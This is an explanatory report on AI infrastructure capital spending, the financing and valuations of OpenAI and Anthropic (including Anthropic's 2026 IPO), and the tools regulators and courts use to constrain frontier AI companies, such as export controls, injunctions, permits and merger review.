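# AI infrastructure spending, frontier lab valuations, and the power of regulators and courts

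## What governance leverage is and how money can change it

A few companies build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and a few others supply the chips and data centers behind them. Legislatures, regulators and courts are trying to constrain these companies while the companies raise sums with few precedents. In November 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time. The sale raised $81.31 billion, the largest stock-market debut on record, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). A simultaneous private share sale brought the total to $107.3 billion, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Can a regulator or a court still make a company change course when it can raise that much at once?

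Governance leverage is a public body's ability to make a company do what it would not otherwise do, or a company's ability to prevent that. By this definition, a company that publishes safety tests because its customers insist on them has not yielded to a regulator, even if a law requires the same tests.

A fairly clear case of public leverage came on the afternoon of June 12, 2026, when the US Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody the same day. It disputed the grounds for the directive in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Commerce ended the controls on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department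 terminated export controls* (2026).

Another developer's decision that month is harder to classify. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that the developer released its new models first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, though not ordered it to. Anthropic's shutdown two weeks earlier may have made the request persuasive, in which case leverage over one company also influenced a second. But if the developer would have staged its release anyway, leverage played no part.

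Anthropic pushed back against the government the same year. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow two, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). President Trump and Secretary of War Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, told every federal agency to stop using its products, and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, after remarking in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the record behind the government's actions was "slim". On September 25 an appeals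 court in Washington upheld a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

Leverage does not guarantee good policy. Anthropic said in June that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Governments also differ in how much leverage they have. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) estimate in *Sovereign by necessity?* that the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI. Allied governments that used Fable and Mythos in June lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

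### The three layers of the industry and who pays whom

Chip makers, led by Nvidia, design the processors. Hyperscalers, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, run very large cloud data centers full of those processors. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The upper layers ultimately sell the lower ones compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models.

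Money flows the other way, with people and businesses paying the developers, the developers renting compute from the hyperscalers, and the hyperscalers buying chips. A hyperscaler's spending on chips, buildings and power equipment is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets, while a developer's rent is a running cost. Since the rent helps pay for the capex, adding the two counts some of the same dollars twice.

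In the quarter ending October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. Hyperscalers accounted for $60.1 billion of the data center revenue, and smaller AI clouds, industrial firms and other businesses for the remaining $47.5 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 55 percent of its $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic has also committed to minimum payments of $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, its three big cloud suppliers. It owes these sums whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the clouds deliver it, according to Sean's *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (2026). OpenAI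 depended even more heavily on one supplier in 2025. About 81 percent of its cost of revenue, roughly the direct cost of serving customers, went to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, which relied on press reports of OpenAI's accounts.

Some of this money comes back as investment. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, Amazon and Alphabet have put billions into Anthropic, and Nvidia has invested in both developers and in smaller cloud companies that buy its chips. DW's *AI ecosystem's 'circular' investment* (2026) describes a pattern in which a supplier invests in a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. By May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made up more than $1 trillion of the estimated $2 trillion in orders that the big cloud companies had yet to fill, according to ComSoc's *Merry-go-round of dog chasing his tail* (2026).

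Because of these ties, an order that stopped either developer from selling its models would also hurt the developer's suppliers, giving them reason to fight it. But a regulator can also put pressure on a developer through its suppliers, since the developer needs compute to train models.

The layers overlap. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, runs a cloud business, and sells chips to Anthropic. Anthropic plans to set up its own data centers and to spend up to $567 billion on compute, as Forlini reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

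### The tools public bodies have

How much a fine deters a company depends on the expected penalty, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the probability of having to pay it. A one in fifty chance of paying a $1 billion fine is an expected penalty of $20 million, so a company that stands to gain $100 million from breaking the rule may decide to risk it.

Permits give governments leverage earlier, before there is anything to fine. A data center needs land, power and usually the consent of a local authority. Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data center projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the monitoring group Data Center Watch cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). That count combines blocked and delayed projects, and a delay may change little about what a developer eventually builds.

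A lawsuit can end in an order to pay money or in an injunction, which is a court order to do something or stop doing it. The difference matters for rich companies, which can pay damages from their reserves and carry on as before but cannot lawfully continue what an injunction forbids. Injunctions can bind governments too. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada asked a court to block the June directive, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority.

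Governments are also customers. The full value of Anthropic's Pentagon contract was little more than 1 percent of what the company earned in the first half of 2026. The ban on dealings with defense contractors potentially gave the government much more leverage, because it also threatened Anthropic's sales to private firms.

Export controls let a government require a license to transfer a product abroad or to foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski take the June directive as proof that producer governments have "both the legal power and the political will" to decide which countries may use frontier models. The directive did show political will, but the legal power is less certain because the Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. As Mayer Brown points out, three of the department's advisory opinions had been understood to mean that remote access to cloud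 software is not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to extend the law to remote access.

Merger review, finally, allows competition authorities to stop one company from buying another. Nvidia's agreement to acquire Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the kind of deal that falls within its scope. Authorities gauge a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, four equal firms score 2,500, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated the index for each step of the AI supply chain:

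| Step in the supply chain | Index |
|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 |
| High-bandwidth memory for AI chips | 4,174 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 |

The narrowest bottlenecks are upstream of the chip designers, under foreign or state control. Akimitsu argues that antitrust law cannot reach them and that governments turn to export controls and industrial policy instead. The low score for models is a better measure of whose models people use than of how many companies could train the next one.

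### How money can blunt or sharpen the tools

Political scientists distinguish two kinds of business power, instrumental and structural. Babic, Huijzer and colleagues (2022) try to combine them in a single framework in *How does business power operate?* Instrumental power is influence a company buys through deliberate acts such as lobbying, donations and litigation. Suppose a state legislature is drafting a bill that requires outside audits of AI models. A developer hires a dozen lobbyists and donates to the committee chair's campaign, and legislators remove the audit clause. Structural power is influence a company has because a government needs its investment, whether or not the company lobbies. Suppose instead that the governor drops the audit clause before anyone from the company calls, because a data center under construction will soon fund a third of a county's schools.

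Lobbying and campaign money are the most visible of the instrumental routes. A super PAC is a US campaign group that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. One such group, Leading the Future, started with $140 million, including a reported $50 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to support candidates friendly to AI. Litigation is another route. A company that can afford years of appeals may wear down an agency with a fixed budget, or persuade it to settle for less. A company can also outbid the state for experts. An agency that cannot match the industry's salaries ends up asking the industry how its technology works, and the R Street Institute has published a warning that lawmakers short of expertise turn to the firms they mean to regulate.

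All three routes can lead to regulatory capture, in which a regulator or law comes to serve the industry it is meant to constrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist George Stigler's blunter claim that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry". Capture can also produce strict rules, because an established company may welcome a demanding rule that its smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

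Structural power works through dependence on investment, and it is stronger when a company can threaten to leave. Babic and colleagues call this an exit option, which gives a company more power when moving costs it less. At the extreme, a company becomes too big to fail, meaning it is so important to the economy that people expect the government to rescue it. But companies can also depend on governments. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper, 2016) gives the example of the largest American banks. The US government could not let them collapse, but they made most of their money in a market it regulated.

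Large sums can also make regulators' tools more effective, because few organizations can pay for frontier training and regulators therefore have fewer to watch. The equipment is also bulky and stays in one place. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that relatively few large data centers hold the vast majority of AI chips by performance, and that a small number of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. This concentration helps governments most before a model exists, since training may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, while a finished model can run on a handful and is easy to copy. Barnett also rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, but society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse. If that is right, regulators should worry more about the structural power that comes from this dependence than about lobbying.

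Courts can also seize a company's property, including buildings, equipment and bank balances, but its valuation is a poor guide to how much they could take. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and a fully diluted valuation also counts shares that the company has promised or reserved but not yet issued. Neither figure measures how much money the company has. The November offering valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, but the public and private sales together raised about 7 percent of that.

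A company that raises money from the public also takes on duties to disclose. Before Anthropic filed to list its shares, outsiders could not tell whether the compute deals that developers announced set minimum payments or upper limits. The filing set out when Anthropic can cancel and when it must pay regardless. As Kahn describes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026), it also showed that the company is vulnerable because its cloud bills are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. A regulator who knows this can estimate how long Anthropic could withstand a halt in sales, and therefore how much an order to stop selling would hurt it.

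There are three competing views of where this leads. The first is that scale puts the companies beyond control, the second is that scale makes them easier to govern, and the third is that political will matters more than money. Supporters of these views disagree about whether regulators can detect violations and impose penalties large enough to hurt the companies, whether courts can change what the companies do, whether the companies' money decides elections and laws, whether governments hold back because they depend on the spending, and whether investors restrain the companies or encourage them.

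## How much is being spent on AI infrastructure

Estimates of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 range from about $700 billion to almost $1 trillion. They differ because analysts include different companies, twelve-month periods and kinds of payment. The totals also cover warehouses and other assets that have little to do with AI.

### What each estimate counts

Four hyperscalers' October guidance (their public spending forecasts) for 2026 totals $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Amazon forecast $220 billion, Alphabet $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion.

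The financial data company FactSet (2026) also counts Oracle, which is building data centers for OpenAI. In July it expected the five companies to spend more than $690 billion in cash over their 2026 fiscal years, which end in different months. Its figure for the calendar year was close to $800 billion, including finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat as purchases on credit) and customer prepayments (money paid before the customer receives the capacity).

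The market research firm TrendForce expects those five companies and four Chinese ones (ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu) to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

The credit rating agency Standard & Poor's leaves out the Chinese companies and adds SpaceX. The $1.3 trillion in its announcement, S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026), could be spending in 2027 alone or a running total through 2027. The first is more likely because Fitzgerald expects the four biggest spenders to reach about $1 trillion in 2027, which would already put their combined spending for 2026 and 2027 above $1.7 trillion.

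| Estimate | Companies | Period | Amount | Are leases included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company guidance, added up by Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft | 2026 | $720–740 billion | Partly |
| FactSet, cash only | Those four and Oracle | Fiscal 2026 | Over $690 billion | No |
| FactSet, broader measure | Same five | 2026 | Close to $800 billion | Finance leases |
| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Same five and four Chinese firms | 2026 | $957 billion | Not stated |
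| TrendForce, in Telecompaper | Same nine | 2027 | Over $1.5 trillion | Not stated |
| S&P Global Ratings | The five US cloud firms and SpaceX | Probably 2027 alone | Over $1.3 trillion | Not stated |

Even the guidance total combines figures that companies define differently. Amazon forecasts cash spending. Meta's range includes principal payments on finance leases, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026), and FactSet notes that Microsoft's guidance also includes finance leases.

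None of these totals separates AI from other spending. Standard & Poor's headline refers to AI infrastructure, but its figure is the companies' combined capex. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion that Amazon spent in the third quarter, and the company also pays for warehouses and vehicles for its retail business. *Hyperscaler Capex 2026 Estimates*, a preliminary forecast by the credit research firm CreditSights, put the AI share of hyperscaler capex in 2026 at about 75 percent, or roughly $450 billion. That implies total capex of about $600 billion, which the companies' guidance has since exceeded. The same share of the October guidance would be about $550 billion. AI spending may well be higher than that, because demand for AI drove most of the increases in guidance since the forecast.

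The four big American companies' spending guidance adds up to about three quarters of TrendForce's nine-company total of $957 billion. This share is approximate because TrendForce may assign the four companies different amounts than their guidance does. In May, for example, TrendForce used $190 billion for Microsoft, while Microsoft's October figure for the calendar year was $170 billion. The share also depends on which other companies are included. The same four make up about 89 percent of the total in *AI Credit*, a study of seven companies by the rating agency KBRA.

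### Money spent, money committed and money forecast

By the end of September the four companies had spent over $515 billion. They spent $210 billion of that in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Subtracting $515 billion from their guidance leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter, about the same as in the third.

But the company figures do not fit that result. Alphabet's guidance leaves it $63–73 billion to spend in the last quarter, and Meta's leaves $49–59 billion. Microsoft expects to spend more than $50 billion, according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026). If the four-company total is right, only about $43 billion remains for Amazon, which spent $78.7 billion in the previous quarter. Amazon probably won't cut its spending that much. Fitzgerald's quarterly figures for Amazon include finance leases and Amazon's guidance does not,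 so the subtraction probably gives too low a number for the last quarter.

Outside analysts' forecasts have risen much more than company guidance. In October 2025, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast more than $520 billion for eight of the nine companies, excluding ByteDance. In May 2026, TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx* (2026) forecast $830 billion for all nine, and by October the forecast was $957 billion. Adding ByteDance explains little of the increase, because TrendForce's growth rates imply that the nine companies spent about $465 billion in 2025, only $45 billion more than it had expected from the eight.

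Longer-term forecasts are even less certain. In January the rating agency Moody's expected at least $3 trillion of data center investment worldwide over five years, according to Insurance Journal (2026). By late summer, S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) cited Wall Street analysts who expected Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle alone to spend $5.3 trillion by 2030. These five had spent $1.1 trillion over the previous five years. The yearly figures in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* add up to $1.1 trillion for 2021–2025 and $5.4 trillion for 2026–2030, which is almost the same. This agreement is weak confirmation, since both sources rely on analysts' consensus forecasts and probably cover the same companies.

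At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for equipment, inventory and energy, plus $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its expected capex for 2026. Alphabet can lower its capex guidance at the next earnings call, but it would have to renegotiate or break contracts to get out of these commitments. A regulator could therefore influence what Alphabet builds more easily before it signs contracts than after.

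Announced projects are the least certain category of AI infrastructure spending. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data center capacity in China by the end of 2026. They exclude about 20 gigawatts of projects with completion dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. Including both would triple the total.

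### How much of the increase is higher prices

Some of the growth in spending covers higher component prices rather than additional computing power. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to rise from about $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027, while shipments grow by almost 36 percent, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Revenue per server would therefore rise by about 40 percent, partly because the machines are more powerful and partly because of shortages, especially of memory chips.

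TrendForce estimates in *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) that memory will take 47 percent of the cloud companies' capex in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It also expected their total capex to grow by half, so for every $100 they spend in 2026, they would spend $150 in 2027. Spending on everything except memory, including processors, buildings and power equipment, would then fall from $53 to $48. That fall is hard to reconcile with 36 percent more servers, so the estimated memory share is probably too high. The upward trend is less doubtful, because FactSet also names memory as a main cause of higher spending.

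### How the companies pay for it

Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for almost all of their capex out of operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in after running costs. Free cash flow is what remains after capex. By Fitzgerald's count, the combined free cash flow of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft fell from $209.1 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62.4 billion in the year to September 2026. Amazon's fell from $14.8 billion to negative $42.4 billion.

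Alphabet's free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter for the first time in its 22 years as a public company, according to Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026). It was negative $5.9 billion that quarter and negative $9.1 billion in the third, according to Gerut's *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Yet Alphabet made a profit of $26.2 billion in the third quarter. Both are possible because a company pays for a server at once but subtracts its cost from profit over several years. Besides its capital spending, Alphabet also paid a European Commission fine that quarter and bought inventory for customers of its own chips.

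Alphabet's capex was 121 percent of its operating cash flow, and it covered the gap by selling $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes, a form of debt, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). These sales brought in more than four times the shortfall, so Alphabet was also building up cash for later. In June it had announced a share offering of almost $85 billion. Gerut describes the whole sum as money for the AI buildout, but according to FactSet, about $45 billion was for general purposes such as AI capex, and the remaining $40 billion was mainly to cover taxes on employees' stock awards.

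Other companies have borrowed more too. FactSet found that new debt rose from 9 percent of the five hyperscalers' capex in fiscal 2024 to 32 percent in the year to mid-2026, bringing their total debt to about $700 billion. US hyperscalers issued $115 billion of debt in the first three months of 2026, compared with $70 billion in all of 2025, according to The DESK's *Hyperscaler spending rings credit alarm bells*.

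This debt is still small compared with earnings for four of the five companies, which each owe about one year's earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization, or less. Oracle owes far more relative to its earnings, and Standard & Poor's cut Oracle's credit rating in July to one notch above speculative grade. Oracle is also spending the most relative to its size. Early in the year, CreditSights' *Hyperscaler Capex 2026* put Oracle's capex for 2026 at 86 percent of sales, compared with 54 percent for Meta and 25 percent for Amazon.

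Leases and joint ventures keep some of the cost out of capex. Meta owns 20 percent of data center projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion. It has committed to contribute about $8 billion, and its partners supply the other $33 billion. Meta will rent the Texas site from 2028 and the Louisiana site from 2029. Its capex therefore excludes most of the construction cost, even though the data centers are being built for its benefit.

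FactSet counts about $820 billion of lease-related commitments that do not yet appear as liabilities on the five companies' balance sheets. S&P Global Ratings warns that special purpose vehicles and residual value guarantees make credit risk harder to judge. A special purpose vehicle is a separate company that exists to own and finance one project. Under a residual value guarantee, the tenant promises to make up the difference if the building or equipment is worth less than expected when the lease ends, so the tenant keeps part of the risk without owning the asset.

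Forecasts differ on how long the companies will need outside money. S&P Global Ratings expects negative free operating cash flow for all six of its companies in 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. FactSet was more optimistic about Alphabet and Microsoft in July, though Alphabet's two negative quarters have since made its forecast for that company look doubtful. *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) quotes an analyst at Arete Research who expected the four largest hyperscalers to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses generate. On that estimate, lenders and shareholders would have to provide a third of the money. The total now looks low, since guidance for 2026 and Fitzgerald's expectation for 2027 together almost reach it before any spending in 2028 is counted.

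### How fast AI chips lose value

Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over its expected useful life. If a company buys $60 billion of chips and expects them to last six years, it subtracts $10 billion a year from its profits. If they last three years, it should subtract $20 billion. Alphabet assumes about six years for servers and networking equipment, which made up 65 percent of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter, and seven to 40 years for data centers.

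Critics think six years is far too long. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* (2025), a draft paper on competition in AI, estimates that AI chips stay useful for one to three years. It cites an unnamed Google architect who thought chips would last three years at most because heavy use wears them out. It also argues that newer chips make older ones uncompetitive, since Nvidia's 2024 generation runs models four to five times faster than the one from two years earlier. The consulting firm Bain had estimated that by 2030 AI companies would fall about $800 billion a year short of the revenue they need. Assuming shorter chip lives, the draft raises this to more than $1.5 trillion.

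Market prices so far suggest that AI chips stay useful for more than three years. FactSet reports that rental rates and second-hand prices have held up well for Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, which came out three to six years ago. If most chips failed within three years, or if nobody wanted old ones, these prices should have collapsed. They are better evidence than one engineer's estimate, but they come from a period of shortage. Customers who cannot get new chips will pay for old ones, and may stop once supply catches up. Assuming a life of five or six years therefore looks reasonable while chips are scarce, but riskier afterwards.

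How long chips last affects governments' leverage over AI companies as well as the companies' profits. FactSet estimates that short-lived computing equipment makes up about 60 percent of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, up from 43 percent in 2022, and that a growing share of spending will go to replacing old equipment. A company whose chips last three years has to buy replacements twice as often as one whose chips last six, so governments that control the supply, for example through export licenses, could put pressure on it sooner.

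### Comparison with national income and earlier booms

The United States produces a little over $30 trillion of goods and services a year, so the four companies' guidance equals a little over 2 percent of national output. The comparison is rough because the companies spend some of the money abroad and some on things other than AI. That share is larger than in the American telecom boom, when telecom companies' investment reached a little over 1 percent around 2000, but well below that of Britain's railway boom, which by common estimates took about 7 percent of national income at its peak in 1847.

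The current boom stands out for how few companies are paying for it. S&P Global calculates that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle accounted for 13 percent of capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30 percent in 2025, and analysts expect their share to reach 52 percent by 2028. Because spending is so concentrated, a cutback by any one of them could affect the whole economy.

S&P Global also compares capex with depreciation to show how quickly companies are adding assets relative to how quickly existing ones wear out. This ratio is now higher than at the peak of the dot-com boom. The financing has been safer, however. In 2021 the companies in the index held 3.3 times their annual capex in cash, three times the ratio at the dot-com peak. They have been drawing down these reserves since, partly to pay for AI, and S&P Global thinks the main risk is that companies will switch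 from cash to debt before the investments have paid off. FactSet's figures on new borrowing suggest that this switch is under way.

An AI bust would also differ from the 2001 telecom crash in the assets it left behind. After the telecom crash, new companies could buy long-lived networks very cheaply. *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap* argues that chips will be too old by the time of an AI crash to help new entrants in the same way, so the companies that dominate before the crash may still dominate after it. That is plausible for chips, but new entrants could still buy buildings and power connections, which last much longer.

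### Where the spending takes place

In June the research firm Dell'Oro raised its forecast for worldwide data center capital spending in 2026 to more than $1 trillion, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2026). The forecast includes projects in Europe and the Gulf states, as well as sovereign clouds, which keep computing under a particular country's control.

TrendForce's $957 billion covers all the capex of nine companies, including offices and warehouses, while Dell'Oro's total covers only data centers but includes every company. The difference between the two totals, roughly $43 billion, therefore doesn't show how much everyone else is spending. Nvidia's data center sales to customers other than hyperscalers exceeded that amount in a single quarter.

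Capacity gives a clearer regional picture than spending. Everlyn and colleagues expect the United States to have 56 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2026, about half of the world total. China has over 24 gigawatts, the rest of Asia and the Pacific about 15, and Latin America about 2. Europe, the Middle East and Africa together have about 14, so the Gulf has less than that. These figures cover all kinds of data centers and are grouped by location, which may differ from the owner's home region.

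The gap in spending between the US and China is wider than the gap in capacity. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu spent a combined $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than double the year before, and all three had negative free cash flow. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft spent about $172 billion in the same quarter. The Chinese figure excludes ByteDance, the country's largest spender, which is private and rents nearly all of its data center space. State-owned telecom carriers hold about a third of China's data center capacity, so the government directly controls part of the infrastructure.

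China's largest AI sites are also much smaller than America's. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) compares Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data center in the world. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to count the cooling units on each Horinger building and estimated from these how much power its computers could use. They estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, assuming four months between sale and installation.

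By this method, Horinger has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or 7 percent of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of the American site. They found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has cost $6.4 billion so far and projects that it will reach about 141,000 H100 equivalents in early 2028.

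Everlyn and colleagues report that 100-megawatt facilities in China routinely take less than a year to build, largely without the power shortages and public protests that slow construction elsewhere. Cottier and Bye attribute Huawei's lag behind Nvidia in chip performance and efficiency to US export controls. If they are right, Horinger is an example of a government limiting how much computing power a company can get for its money.

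## What the frontier developers are worth and how they are financed

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta pay for most of their data centers with cash from older businesses such as retail, advertising and software. OpenAI and Anthropic have no older business, so they depend on customers and investors. Since the start of 2023, investors have paid or promised the two companies more than $400 billion.

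### Funding rounds since 2023

In a funding round, a private company sells new shares to selected investors at an agreed price. The post-money valuation is that price multiplied by the total number of shares, including the new ones, so it includes the cash raised in the round. For example, Anthropic's post-money valuation of $965 billion in May 2026 included the $65 billion it had just raised.

| Date | Company | Sum raised | Valuation | Main investors |
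|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | OpenAI | $10 billion, in stages | About $29 billion | Microsoft |
| May 2023 | Anthropic | $446 million | $4 billion | Spark Capital |
| March 2024 | Anthropic | $5.5 billion | $18.1 billion | Amazon and others |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | $6.6 billion | $157 billion | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia |
| November 2024 | Anthropic | $4 billion | Not stated | Amazon |
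| March 2025 | Anthropic | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion | Lightspeed |
| March 2025 | OpenAI | $40 billion | $300 billion | SoftBank |
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | $183 billion | ICONIQ, Fidelity, Lightspeed |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | $380 billion | GIC (a Singapore state fund), Coatue |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | $852 billion | Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and others |
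| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | $965 billion | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia, Amazon |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | $11 billion so far | $1.25 trillion | Not disclosed |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | $117.6 billion | $1.49 trillion | The public and seven suppliers |

Notice.co's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists Anthropic's rounds up to 2024, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Becomes World’s Most Valuable AI Startup at $965 Billion* covers its May 2026 round. OpenAI's March valuation comes from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). OpenAI's January 2023 and November 2026 terms come from press reports, so they are less certain than the rest.

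In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of their shares at a valuation of $500 billion. The table does not include this sale, from which OpenAI received no money.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has paid for its growth from its operations. By mid-2026 Anthropic had taken in $126.8 billion of capital and had yet to produce any free cash flow overall, according to the private-company data firm PitchBook (2026). Anthropic's annualized revenue was 37 cents per dollar of capital, and OpenAI's was 16 cents.

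### How Anthropic sold its shares

Anthropic filed confidentially in early June for an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the general public, and published the filing on October 26. Primack's *Anthropic files for its IPO* (2026) reported speculation at that point that the company might raise about $100 billion at a $2 trillion valuation.

On November 5, after Democrats won both houses of Congress, the technology-heavy Nasdaq had its worst day in 19 months because investors feared closer scrutiny of AI and data centers. Potential buyers pressed Anthropic for a lower price, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic targets US$1 trillion IPO valuation* (2026).

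On November 10 Anthropic announced an IPO price range of $70 to $78 a share. It planned to offer 825 million shares, which would raise up to $64.4 billion. About 801 million were new shares, and the other 24 million belonged to its seven co-founders. Five days later, investors had ordered close to seven times the number of shares on offer, as Dina reports in *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026).

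Because demand was strong, Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares in its IPO. On November 18, Anthropic and existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a record $81.3 billion. Anthropic received $79.4 billion and the selling shareholders received the rest, according to NPR's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (2026).

Trading began the next day, and the price rose as much as 34 percent before closing just over $97, about 17 percent above the offer price, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026). On the second day it fell almost to $83 before closing at $88.91.

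Anthropic's public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed. The total exceeded the $81.3 billion in the headlines because the underwriters, the banks that managed the sale, used their full option to buy 15 percent more shares at the offer price. Seven suppliers bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares at the same price.

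The listing is the largest on record with or without the extra shares. SpaceX, the previous record holder, raised $75 billion in June, or $86.2 billion after its banks used the same kind of option.

Anthropic gained nothing from the first day's rise. If it had sold its 1.1 billion new shares at $97 instead of $83, it would have raised about $15 billion more. That gain went to the investors who bought at $83 and could sell at the higher price, though more than half of it was gone by the end of the second day.

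### What a valuation measures

When Anthropic published its price range, The Straits Times reported a valuation of up to $1.02 trillion, while Euronews' *Anthropic targets valuation of up to $1.4 trillion for blockbuster IPO* (2026) put it almost $400 billion higher. Both used the top price of $78, but they counted different shares.

At $78 a share, the $1.02 trillion valuation implies about 13.1 billion shares, the number already issued. The $1.4 trillion valuation at the same price implies about 17.9 billion, the fully diluted number, which also includes shares that Anthropic has promised or reserved. Dina's fully diluted valuation of $1.49 trillion at $83 a share implies the same 17.9 billion.

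These two share counts give Anthropic's value at any price:

| Price per share | Value of issued shares | Fully diluted value |
|---|---|---|
| $78 (top of the planned range) | $1.02 trillion | $1.40 trillion |
| $83 (offer price) | $1.09 trillion | $1.49 trillion |
| $97 (first-day close) | $1.27 trillion | $1.74 trillion |
| $88.91 (second-day close) | $1.16 trillion | $1.60 trillion |

The values for issued shares may be slightly too low because Anthropic sold about 300 million more new shares than it had planned, roughly 2 percent of the total.

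Anthropic's fully diluted value fell by about $145 billion between the close of its first and second days of trading, which was more than all the money it had just raised. Its cash did not change, because investors were trading shares with one another.

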